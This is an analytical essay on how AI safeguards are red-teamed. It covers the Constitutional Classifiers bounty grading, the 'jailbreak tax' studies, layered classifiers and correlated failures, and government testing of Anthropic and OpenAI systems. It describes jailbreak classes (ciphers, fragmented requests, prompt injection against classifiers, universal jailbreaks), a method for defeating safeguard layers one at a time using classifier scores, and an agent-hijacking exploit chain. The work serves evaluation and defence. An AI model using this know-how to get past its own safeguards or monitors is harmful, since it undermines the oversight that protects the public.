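Anthropic did not explain in its 2025 statement how the government testers used helpful-only variants to score harmful answers, but its research papers describe such a method in some detail.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a bounty programme in which outsiders tried to get a protected Claude model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, Anthropic first collected five answers from a helpful-only model. A language model listed the key technical points in each answer, grouped by topic, and then merged the five lists into one rubric, keeping the points that most of the answers shared. Another language model counted how many of the rubric's topics a red-teamer's answer covered. Anthropic paid for any answer that covered at least half as many topics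 as the helpful-only answers did on average.

A red-teamer needs to cover at least half as many topics as the average helpful-only answer, which is only about a third of the rubric. The rubric merges five helpful-only answers that differ from one another, so a typical one covers about two-thirds of it. If the rubric has 12 topics and the average helpful-only answer covers eight, a red-teamer needs four. In later automated tests, Anthropic lowered the threshold to a quarter of the helpful-only average, with a minimum of two topics, but added a check by another language model that the text answered the original question. The bounty programme did not have this check.

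The choice of bar affects the result. With the bar at half the helpful-only score, none of the 113 reports from red-teamers had passing answers to all ten questions, but nine had passing answers to more than six. When Anthropic required the full level of detail in a helpful-only answer, no report had more than five. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses the same method and 50% bar for a set of eight questions, and adds a small bonus for answers that reach 75%. It describes the reference as coming from "models without safeguards", presumably also helpful-only models.

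The helpful-only model also shows how well an attack could possibly have done. Sharma and colleagues took a tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme and ran them against several versions of the system. The share that produced an answer above the 50% bar was:

| Version | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | about 16% |
| Refusal-trained model | about 14% |
| Refusal-trained model with an input classifier | 2% |
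| Refusal-trained model with input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

Refusal training reduced the attacks' success rate by only about an eighth, though without the first row a reader would probably credit it with stopping 86% of them. Most of the prompts failed even on a model with no training to refuse. The researchers think this is because red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions to get them past the safeguards, so the model was willing to answer but was no longer answering the question on the rubric.

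The 86% success rate mentioned earlier, against a refusal-trained Claude model, comes from the same paper. Before that test, Anthropic removed every prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. This probably explains much of the difference between 86% and 14%, although the questions and the threshold for success also differed.

### The jailbreak tax

A rubric measures how much an answer resembles the reference. To find out how much accuracy an attack costs, researchers need questions with known answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the tax as the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when it answers under a jailbreak:

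jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy when the jailbreak succeeds) / baseline accuracy

Here a jailbreak "succeeds" if the model gives any answer, right or wrong. For example, a model might answer 80% of a set of questions correctly without safeguards. With safeguards on, a jailbreak gets it to answer 90% of the questions, and 60% of those answers are correct. The jailbreak tax is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%, and the absolute loss is 20 percentage points. The overall yield, meaning correct answers as a share of all questions asked, is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%.

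Unlike the yield, the tax ignores refusals. This matters because an attacker can see a refusal and try again, while a wrong answer may go unnoticed, especially by someone who needed the model's help. Errors also accumulate over a long project. If the attacker needs ten correct answers in a row and can retry every refusal, the chance of getting all ten is about 11% with the unprotected model (0.8 to the power of ten) and about 0.6% with the jailbroken one. A tax of 25% on each question therefore cuts the chance of finishing by about 94%. This calculation overstates the effect because it assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them, but it shows why a moderate tax could matter.

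The baseline should also use the same questions that the jailbroken model answered. If the tenth of questions it refused were unusually hard, the unprotected model might get 85% of the remaining questions right, and the tax would be 29%. A tester with a helpful-only model can measure its accuracy on those remaining questions directly.

Nikolić and colleagues needed questions that a model would refuse but whose answers they could mark, so they made models refuse harmless ones. They told some models in the system prompt not to discuss biology or mathematics, and fine-tuned others to decline those subjects. In both cases, they used the original model as the baseline. They couldn't retrain Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they reworded arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, which its existing training made it refuse. They also wrote a third version of each problem, about unicorns and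 magic potions, to check that strange wording alone wasn't causing the errors.

The eight attacks reduced accuracy by very different amounts. The largest losses came from attacks in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the target answers. One of these cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, on primary-school mathematics from 94% to about 8%, a relative loss of 91%. The largest relative loss in the study was 92%. Attacks that fill the prompt with examples of compliance reduced accuracy very little, as did fine-tuning the refusals away. Some attacks recovered nearly all of the original accuracy, so the artificial refusal training could not have done much damage. The other attacks themselves must have caused the losses.

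An attack's success rate was a poor predictor of how much it reduced accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, the rewriting attacks got an answer over 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by as much as 26% across the attacks tested. Two attacks with the same success rate can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker, and a red team that reports only the success rate leaves out that difference.

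### Stronger models lose less

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, repeated the exercise at Anthropic with newer models and more realistic attacks. They ran 28 jailbreaks against five Claude models on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. Most of the attacks came from people who had tried to break Anthropic's real safeguards, through its bounty programme or at the government institutes. Nineteen of the 28 used ciphers or other encodings. For each attack, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would.

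The questions were harmless, so the baseline was the same model with no jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues also calculated accuracy over all the questions, including any the model failed to answer, whereas Nikolić and colleagues left out refusals. The two sets of figures therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

On average, Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its baseline accuracy, and Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. In absolute terms, the losses were 20.4 and 7.1 percentage points. The accuracies for each set of questions show where the losses came from:

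| Questions | Haiku 4.5: baseline → jailbroken | Loss in points (relative) | Opus 4.6, maximum effort: baseline → jailbroken | Loss in points (relative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 64.6% → 39.1% | 25.5 (39%) | 92.4% → 87.3% | 5.1 (6%) |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity) | 82.2% → 55.1% | 27.1 (33%) | 89.9% → 87.8% | 2.1 (2%) |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% → 32.7% | 15.2 (32%) | 71.9% → 67.4% | 4.5 (6%) |
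| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% → 37.5% | 16.2 (30%) | 66.7% → 66.7% | 0 (0%) |
| CloningScenarios (planning DNA cloning) | 57.6% → 39.7% | 17.9 (31%) | 97.0% → 73.2% | 23.8 (25%) |

Two-thirds of Opus 4.6's total loss comes from the cloning questions. On the other four sets, it lost about 3 points on average. Relative and absolute losses need separate columns because they can rank models differently. On the cloning questions, Opus 4.6 lost more points than Haiku 4.5 but a smaller share of its accuracy, and it was still far more accurate with a jailbreak than Haiku 4.5 was without one. For an attacker choosing between models, the accuracy that remains matters more than the accuracy lost. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 with no jailbreak on every set.

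Much of the improvement seems to come from better decoding. In transcripts from three of the models, success at decoding the disguised question had a correlation of 0.79 with performance on the task, and Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, which may well lose even less performance on questions like these.

Nikolić and colleagues, by contrast, found that the tax was about as high for the largest Llama 3.1 model as for the smallest. Differences between the attacks probably explain part of this. The attacks with the highest tax in their 2025 study used a language model to rewrite the request, while Zhu and colleagues used only attacks built from fixed templates. A stronger model can decode a cipher, but it can't recover a detail that a rewrite has dropped. Zhu and colleagues' results therefore don't show that rewriting attacks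 now have a low tax.

An average over 28 jailbreaks can also be misleading, because most of them no longer get past Anthropic's production classifiers. One that still does is an automated method that searches for text the classifiers misjudge, and it reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so this figure is more useful to a developer than the 7.7% average. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less accurate when arguing that it is safe to release.

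Jailbreaks may affect longer tasks differently. In a preliminary test, the researchers gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, which had to search the web, use tools and delegate work to copies of itself. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and about 35% on average across nine jailbreaks, a relative drop of 40%. The model would presumably have attempted the tasks without a jailbreak, so the drop should mostly reflect jailbreaks making it worse at the tasks, with refusals having little effect.

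The losses ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. The agent was supposed to work entirely in cipher but used it in only about 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the cipher, and a real monitor could have read the rest. Using the cipher in every turn might have made the tasks harder, while a better-designed attack might have had smaller losses, so the 40% figure could be too low or too high. I would not rely much on the 40% figure, but I would not apply the 7.7% figure to agents either.

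### How far to trust the scores

Both studies of the jailbreak tax use harmless questions in place of harmful ones, and Zhu and colleagues state that they assume the losses carry over. The choice of questions matters because the average relative loss across all the models was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which demands a lot of reasoning, and 12.0% on WMDP Bio, which mostly tests recall. Someone planning a weapon needs both reasoning and recall. With only five sets of questions, the link between reasoning and loss is suggestive at best, and Nikolić and colleagues found no such pattern when they moved from easy to hard mathematics.

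Multiple-choice questions can also make the tax look smaller, because a model can get some of them right by guessing, while it can't guess its way through an open-ended laboratory procedure. WMDP questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. Haiku 4.5's fall from 82.2% to 55.1% is a third of its accuracy but nearly half of its margin over guessing.

Testers who use real harmful questions avoid these problems but depend on a judge to score the answers. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. Three general language models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the answers that people had labelled harmful, so the same attack could look ten times as successful under one judge as under another. A classifier trained for the job caught 97%, but about one in six of the answers it flagged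 was harmless. Adding innocuous framing around an unchanged harmful answer reversed the language models' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases.

The study recommends that researchers publish their judge's error rates on a sample labelled by people. That takes little effort and would help, but it only tests whether the judge agrees with the labellers. Nikolić and colleagues point out that deciding whether dangerous instructions would work takes expertise, which many human raters lack, and it is circular to assume that a language model has it.

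A rubric makes grading easier because the judge only has to look for listed points. But red-teamers in Anthropic's 2025 programme learned to exploit the rubrics. Some of the best-scoring reports relied on very long answers, which scored well because of their length, and others on rewording the question until it was nearly innocent. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest. They also acknowledge that the grading did not reliably separate general knowledge from information someone could act on, which could produce errors in both directions.

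Rubrics written by language models have their own weaknesses. In *RubricBench* (2026), which covers general tasks, the best automatic method recovered only 53.8% of the criteria that people had written. In one example, a user asked for code to handle every case of a conversion that can't be done completely. People preferred the answer that admitted this, but the model-written rubric gave a higher score to the one that included the features on its list. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of safety and security advice, also used a model to draft its rubrics, but two experts then reviewed each one and often changed it extensively.

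The reference answer may itself be wrong. Merging five helpful-only answers removes a mistake that appears in only one of them, but a mistake the model makes every time goes into the rubric. Answers that repeat the mistake then gain marks, and correct answers lose them. This doesn't matter if the tester wants to know whether the safeguards hold back what the model would otherwise have said, because the helpful-only answer is then the right standard, mistakes included. But if the tester wants to know whether an answer would help someone build a weapon, an expert has to check the reference first.

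### When harmless questions are enough

Harmless questions with known answers are enough to compare how much accuracy a model loses under different attacks, or to track that loss from one model to the next. An ordinary refusal-trained model will answer these questions, so it serves as its own baseline, and outside researchers need no special access. Researchers who study open-weight models can go further, because they can train the refusals away themselves.

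The helpful-only version of a closed model is hard to replace when scoring answers to harmful questions. Experts can write reference answers, and for a small set of questions theirs would probably be better, but they can't show how well the model itself would answer without safeguards. Suppose a jailbroken answer covers four of the 12 points on an expert's rubric. If the helpful-only model covers ten, the jailbreak has lost most of what the model could provide, and one that degrades the answer less might recover the rest. If the helpful-only model also covers four, the attacker already has everything the model can offer. These cases call for different responses, but the developer can't tell them apart from the jailbroken answer alone.

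Testers still need a baseline even when answers are easy to mark. In cybersecurity, a tester can check an exploit by running it, without a reference answer or a judge, but a failure under a jailbreak doesn't show that the model lacks the skill. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to unaligned versions of their models for this kind of test.

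## Finding weaknesses one protective layer at a time

When an attack on the complete product fails, the tester usually can't tell which layer stopped it. The model may have refused, the input classifier may have detected the disguised request, or the output classifier may have cut off an answer the model was giving. Each of these calls for a different next attempt. Testers can identify the layer if they have access to configurations with only some of the safeguards, or can see each layer's result.

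### Three layers that each miss one attempt in fifty

Suppose a product has an input classifier, a refusal-trained model and an output classifier. Each lets through 1 attempt in 50, and passing one layer doesn't affect the chance of passing the others. A tester who sees only the final result needs an attempt that passes all three, which has a chance of 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50, or 1 in 125,000. The search therefore takes 125,000 attempts on average. A team that stopped after 5,000 would have about a 4% chance of finding anything, and might well report that the safeguards were strong.

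The tester could instead work with three versions of the model, each with only one layer switched on. If getting past one layer takes 50 attempts on average, getting past all three separately takes about 150. If the tester can then combine the three partial successes into one attack, the search is over 800 times shorter than it would be against all three layers at once.

Testers may not need separate versions if every layer records its verdict without blocking anything, because each attempt then tests all three layers at once. The tester keeps whatever worked against each layer and varies the rest, which takes about 91 attempts on average. A numerical score is more useful than a verdict because it shows whether a failed attempt came close.

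Testing layers separately also exposes a broken layer that the working ones hide. If a configuration mistake disabled the input classifier, 1 in 2,500 attempts would get through the example product's remaining safeguards. That is 50 times the rate with the classifier working, but a team making 500 blind attempts would have about an 82% chance of finding nothing. If only the input classifier were switched on, the team would notice the fault within a few attempts.

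The figure of 150 assumes that the layers fail independently and that the partial successes can be combined. Both assumptions are doubtful.

### Layers that fail together

For two layers that let through shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attempts, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that passes both as:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always miss the same attempts. For two layers that each miss 1 attempt in 50, the formula gives:

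| Correlation | Share passing both layers | Average blind attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04% | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.24% | about 420 |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | about 98 |
| 1 | 2% | 50 |

Attacking the two layers separately takes about 100 attempts whatever the correlation. Separate testing is therefore 25 times faster than blind testing when the layers are independent, about four times faster at a correlation of 0.1, and no faster at 0.5. When the layers are strongly correlated, separate testing would still show which layer had stopped an attack, but the product is so much weaker than it looks that blind testing would find the hole anyway.

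Defence-in-depth relies on different safeguards making different mistakes, but according to Alotaibi and Ahmed, nobody had measured whether they do for any pair of language-model safeguards. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and ran a fresh automated attack against each one for 100 harmful requests. They compared which requests got past each safeguard.

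The safeguards' failures overlapped heavily, but the safeguards may not have been the cause. The results of two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards measurably exceeded that. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, and adjusting for this removed 71% of the association between failures in pairs that did not include the stack's dedicated guard classifier.

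This experiment also compared requests, while the formula above applies to a single prompt tested against both layers. An attacker may get the same request past two layers by using a different prompt for each, when either prompt would have been blocked by the other layer. Beating every layer separately therefore shows only that each one can be beaten. The tester still needs to run the combined attack against the complete stack.

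When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the complete stack, more attacks got through than they had predicted from measuring each layer separately. This was true in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The stack also refused more harmless requests than they had predicted (83%, against a predicted 60%).

Of the seven safeguards, the guard classifier cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, the next best cut it only to 65%, and the other five had no measurable effect. Under a different attack with a thirtieth of the search budget, the guard classifier let through 19%. The models are old and small, and production classifiers are probably much stronger, so these percentages won't carry over to production systems. But a layer's measured strength evidently depends a lot on the attack used.

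Some attacks bypass certain layers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this with invented detection rates for malicious instructions. If a user types the instructions, the model stops 60% of them, the input classifier 70% and the output filter 50%, so 6% get past all three. If the instructions are in a document that the model retrieves, the input classifier never scans them. The model alone lets through 80%, adding the input classifier reduces this only to 76%, and adding the output filter reduces it to 42%.

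Developers can try to make failures overlap less. For its GPT-5.6 models, released in 2026, OpenAI trained refusals in biology separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate" them. This is a sensible precaution, but separate training does not guarantee separate failures. Most of the safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack shared no training data, and their failures still overlapped.

### Attacks that get past one layer and fail at the next

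Combining partial successes is harder than the 150 figure implies, because a change that gets an attack past one layer can make it fail against another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes attacks that hid a harmful request from the input classifier by splitting the request into pieces. Once the model began to answer, it often put the pieces back together in a form that a classifier reading the whole exchange could recognise.

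Testers can manage this by adding layers one at a time and keeping the earlier ones switched on. In the three-layer example, suppose an attack changed to beat a new layer still beats each earlier layer only half the time. The search then takes 50 attempts for the first layer, 100 for the second and 200 for the third, or 350 in all. If the changed attack beats each earlier layer only one time in ten, the search takes 5,550 attempts, which is still far below 125,000. The advantage disappears only if the changed attack beats each earlier layer no more often than a random attempt would.

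An attack can also get past every layer but make the answer much worse. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, spent 80 hours attacking GPT-5 through OpenAI's API. According to OpenAI, FAR.AI found several weaknesses that defeated some of the layers, and one possible attack that bypassed the monitoring system but greatly reduced the quality of the output. It found no attack that evaded every layer and still produced a high-quality answer.

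As the work on the jailbreak tax showed, though, some attacks cost a strong model very little. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours of computing to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. It then ran the best one it found on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that take many steps:

| Condition | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, no blocking | 83.6% |
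| Jailbreak, no blocking | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, safeguards as first tested | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

The second row shows that the model kept almost all of its ability when jailbroken, so the safeguards caused nearly all of the drop to 10%. The final 0% applies to one attack that OpenAI already knew about.

### What the government testers received in 2025

The fullest public accounts of this kind of testing are still the two from September 2025. Over about a year, CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. From May 2025, UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. (CAISI's work on hijacking ChatGPT Agent was a separate exercise.)

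| Kind of access | From Anthropic | From OpenAI | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with protections removed | Versions from "completely unprotected" to fully protected, and helpful-only variants | Helpful-only variants with some guardrails removed | Developing attacks before facing the defences; scoring answers; measuring capability |
| Prototypes | Early and later classifiers | Unreleased safeguard systems | Finding weaknesses before release |
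| Documents | Safeguard design, known vulnerabilities, internal reports, detailed content policy | Internal policy on biological misuse | Choosing where to look |
| Feedback from safeguards | Classifier scores in real time | Written reasoning of the safety monitors | Refining attacks; finding weaknesses faster |
| Switches | Supplied through the range of versions | Selected mitigations and account enforcement turned off | Testing one component at a time |

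OpenAI stated a purpose only for the monitors' reasoning and the switches, so the rest of the last column mostly follows Anthropic's explanation.

A classifier score shows how close an attempt came to passing, so a tester can keep the changes that lower it. A monitor's written reasoning can show why an attempt failed, for instance because the monitor detected the subject or rated the answer too specific. Charnock and colleagues place filter thresholds, the scores at which a filter blocks, in the most experimental of their three access levels. But a tester who sees both the scores and which attempts were blocked can estimate the threshold without being given it.

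Documents also save testers time. Anthropic gave the institutes the specific requests its policy prohibited and its criteria for judging answers. Without these, a tester could spend days extracting something the developer never meant to block.

Testing with bans switched off leaves out a delay that real attackers would face. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, and recommends testing components separately and combining the results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, the paper behind that post, shows how to do this for bans. The developer leaves the red team's accounts open but tells the testers each time they would have been banned. A separate test measures how long it takes to recover from a ban, and the developer adds that time to the red team's total for each ban. If a jailbreak took 40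 hours and would have triggered 12 bans, and recovering from each ban takes three hours, the estimate is 76 hours.

Anthropic spoke to its testing partners every day during critical phases. OpenAI met UK AISI about once a week and built new configurations in response to its results, so the testers could follow up a suspicion about one component.

### What the testers found and the companies repaired

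Anthropic lists five classes of weakness:

- Prompt injection, meaning text that misled the early classifiers themselves. Anthropic patched these weaknesses.
- A universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a way its standard detection missed. Anthropic restructured its safeguard architecture because patching that one attack would have left the rest of its class.
- Ciphers and character substitutions. Anthropic improved its detection of disguised content.
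- Universal jailbreaks that obscured the request and the answer, tailored to Anthropic's own defences. Anthropic made targeted changes to its filters.
- An automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using this result to improve its safeguards when it published.

Attacks in the fourth class probably benefited most from privileged access, because it is hard to tailor an attack to defences one can't see.

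Anthropic didn't describe the new architecture in its statement. It was probably the exchange classifier, since *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives fragmented and obfuscated attacks as the reason for switching to one. The drop of more than half in successful jailbreaks after that switch is based on red-teamers finding 13 serious weaknesses in the old design over 695,000 queries, or one per 53,000, and two in the new design over 226,000, or one per 113,000. Four attacks on the old design got answers to every target question with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, after an average of 27 hours of work. One attack on the new design did so, after 100 hours.

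These results suggest that the new design is better, but they rest on very few successful attacks. If it were no better than the old one, we would expect about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries, and finding only two would not be unusual. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no fully universal jailbreak for a later version, the first to use a cascade of classifiers. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

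At OpenAI, UK AISI's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes in the product, others to fixes in how the system enforced its policies or to further training of the classifiers. UK AISI also found a set of universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitors, by hand and with automated tools, and OpenAI used them to improve the monitors and measure the improvement.

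In its system card for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI describes four rounds of testing and repair that began on an older model, o3, with earlier safeguards. UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI separately found three weaknesses that let attacks through some layers but not all. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure.

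The GPT-5 system card shows most clearly what testing each layer separately can reveal. UK AISI found several jailbreaks that overcame the model's own refusals without making it less capable, but OpenAI's monitor flagged the model's outputs. One jailbreak evaded every layer, and OpenAI was patching it when the card came out. Someone testing only the finished product would have recorded most of these jailbreaks as failed, and OpenAI would not have learnt how much it depended on the monitor.

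OpenAI had other evidence that the monitor was effective. Red-teamers on a platform run by the company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts on GPT-5 and produced 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, which OpenAI sorted into six types. It checked ten examples of each type and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. The other two were grading errors. This is good evidence about attacks like those, but weaker evidence about attackers who, like UK AISI, study the monitor and adapt to it.

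UK AISI also found gaps in how OpenAI had configured its product that could let harmful material enter or leave without any moderation. These gaps were not in any single layer, and testing a classifier in isolation would not reveal them, because the material never reaches the classifier. OpenAI found the end-to-end part of the exercise especially useful for this reason.

### How much the extra access contributed

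Anthropic and OpenAI both say deeper access made the testing more effective. Their explanation is plausible and the findings were substantial, but both companies were describing their own safeguards, and neither ran a comparison group with less access. So nobody knows how many of the weaknesses the same experts would have found in the ordinary product in the same time.

The closest comparison is the work on GPT-5, where UK AISI found an attack that evaded every layer, while FAR.AI, with 80 hours, found none that both evaded every layer and produced a good answer. But UK AISI had worked on these safeguards for months and FAR.AI for a week, so the difference could easily come from time or experience. A proper test would divide similar red-teamers into two groups, give one access to the separate layers and the other access only to the product, and compare the hours each took to find a working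 universal jailbreak. Even a small trial would be informative if the differences are anywhere near as large as in the worked example.

UK AISI published its own account, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, on the same day as the companies. The account is only a few paragraphs long. It confirms that both companies provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, and that this helped the institute's evaluations, but it refers readers to the companies' posts for the findings. OpenAI published the institute's most favourable judgement, which was that OpenAI's full moderation system became substantially stronger. OpenAI added that, towards the end, developing a universal attack triggered so many flags that an ordinary user would probably have been banned.

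AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical commentary on that product's safeguards, points out that once OpenAI had fixed the vulnerabilities red-teamers found, it was no longer clear how hard it was to find new ones. A list of fixed vulnerabilities shows that the testers were productive, but to measure the strength of the repaired system, someone has to attack it again and record how long a successful attack takes.

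### The exercises of 2026

Published results from 2026 do record the time, and they are less reassuring. But they don't show that safeguards got worse, because the subject also changed from biology to cybersecurity.

In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the same finding from the institute itself. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not check whether the final set-up worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. UK AISI therefore did not do the retest that AI Lab Watch calls for in its criticism.

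For GPT-5.6, OpenAI extended privileged feedback to private companies. From 3 June 2026, four red-teaming organisations spent more than a month attacking the system through a special connection. It behaved like the product but also let them see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' labels during each attack. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch.

UK AISI had similar access, plus the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. It found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours, and they appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. Some worked throughout long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the specific attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. UK AISI's results are much worse than OpenAI's own 0% against its best automated attack, and are probably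 a better guide to how the safeguards would perform against a skilled attacker with the same information.

OpenAI's response for its next model, GPT-6 Astra, concentrated on a single layer, the model's own refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about a fifth as many got past that layer. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier testing periods against new versions to catch old weaknesses that return. This keeps past red-teaming useful for longer, but the collection won't include new jailbreaks, like those UK AISI kept finding in GPT-5.6, until someone discovers them.

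## Testing the fully protected system as an attacker would meet it

A product can fail even when each of its safeguards passes its own test. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests, and text can reach the model by 20 routes, such as typed messages, uploaded files and web pages. If the developer forgot to connect the classifier to one route, it would still score 99% when tested alone, but an attacker who used that route would never encounter it.

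UK AISI found configuration faults of this kind at OpenAI, as reported in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025).

Routes can also differ by design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for signs that the model is acting outside the user's instructions. The monitor doesn't cover one of OpenAI's programming interfaces. On some requests through another, it can send an alert but can't pause the conversation, because nothing links the requests. A tester who checked this monitor in the chat product would learn little about how well it protects the other routes.

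### CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI was testing whether an outsider could take over someone else's agent, rather than whether a user could get harmful help, but the test still shows why it matters to test the assembled product.

Early access helped CAISI understand the system's architecture before it attacked the released version, where it found two previously unknown security vulnerabilities. At first, it thought the product's other security measures made them useless to an attacker. It then bypassed those measures by combining the vulnerabilities with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

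The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of CAISI's report.

A conventional security team might well have recorded the two vulnerabilities as unexploitable, and a team that only tested the model's resistance to hijacking would not have known about them. CAISI's team had expertise in both fields. It also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help search for vulnerabilities, so attackers may be able to do the same.

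### The objection that testers have unfair advantages

OpenAI points out that real attackers have neither the privileged access it gave UK AISI nor immunity from bans. It says the institute could therefore find certain failures that would be much harder for malicious users to encounter.

This objection is fair when the results are used to estimate how quickly an outsider could break the safeguards. If a tester with privileged access finds a jailbreak in six hours, that doesn't mean a member of the public could find it that quickly. The jailbreak still matters because the weakness exists whoever finds it, and a developer would rather hear about it from a government institute than from a criminal forum months later. OpenAI uses privileged access in its own red teaming for the same reason. It says in the Astra card that access to the model's reasoning and the internal policies shows its testers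 why attacks succeed or fail, and that fixing what they find strengthens the safeguards against outsiders.

Real attackers also far outnumber testers, have no deadline, and can buy stolen accounts. Their most important advantage is that only one of them has to discover a universal jailbreak. Once someone posts it online, anyone can copy it without the discoverer's skill or access.

Privileged testing is therefore good for finding faults, but measuring how much effort a real attacker would need requires a separate test. That test should use the complete product, with testers who know only what the public knows and whose accounts the developer can ban. A supplement that takes less work would be to give such testers a jailbreak the privileged team has already found, and see whether it still works and how soon it triggers a ban.

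### Hours, flags and bans

Expert hours are the most common measure of effort. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. This took 10 minutes on the earlier system, where a publicly known weakness worked. The later system required a new attack and over seven hours, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would take far longer than an expert. It has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

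Luck also affects these figures. If testers are as likely to succeed in one hour as in the next, a single search that takes seven hours is consistent with a true average of about two to 280 hours. Search times for two equally strong systems would differ by a factor of 40 or more about one time in 20. So the improvement is probably real, especially since the later system needed a new attack, but its exact size is very uncertain.

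The more recent figures are for cybersecurity. They are six hours for GPT-5.5, from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), and often only hours for GPT-5.6. AISI had already found that models are often much easier to jailbreak outside biology, partly because some monitors cover only one subject. It also suggests that subjects with few harmless applications are easier to defend, because blocking requests about them inconveniences fewer legitimate users.

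Safeguards also don't improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that models' scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attacks. AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters much more.

OpenAI reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak of GPT-6 Astra that met its severity criteria, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. That is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say alongside the result how many hours they spent, and finding nothing in 20 hours is much weaker evidence than finding nothing in 2,000. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added mitigations for them.

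Hours of testing are also different from the hours needed for a successful attack, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI's 2025 statement mentions more than 5,000 hours spent testing its biological safeguards. That figure measures how thorough the testing was, but an attack might have taken 10 of those hours or all of them.

Automation makes expert hours a less meaningful measure of effort. In February 2026, AISI announced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Building such a tool may take an expert months, but running it again takes little of anyone's time, so computing is then a better measure. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search against Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, excluding the computing used by the attacking models. That figure is the total for that part of the search, not the computing needed to find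 one jailbreak.

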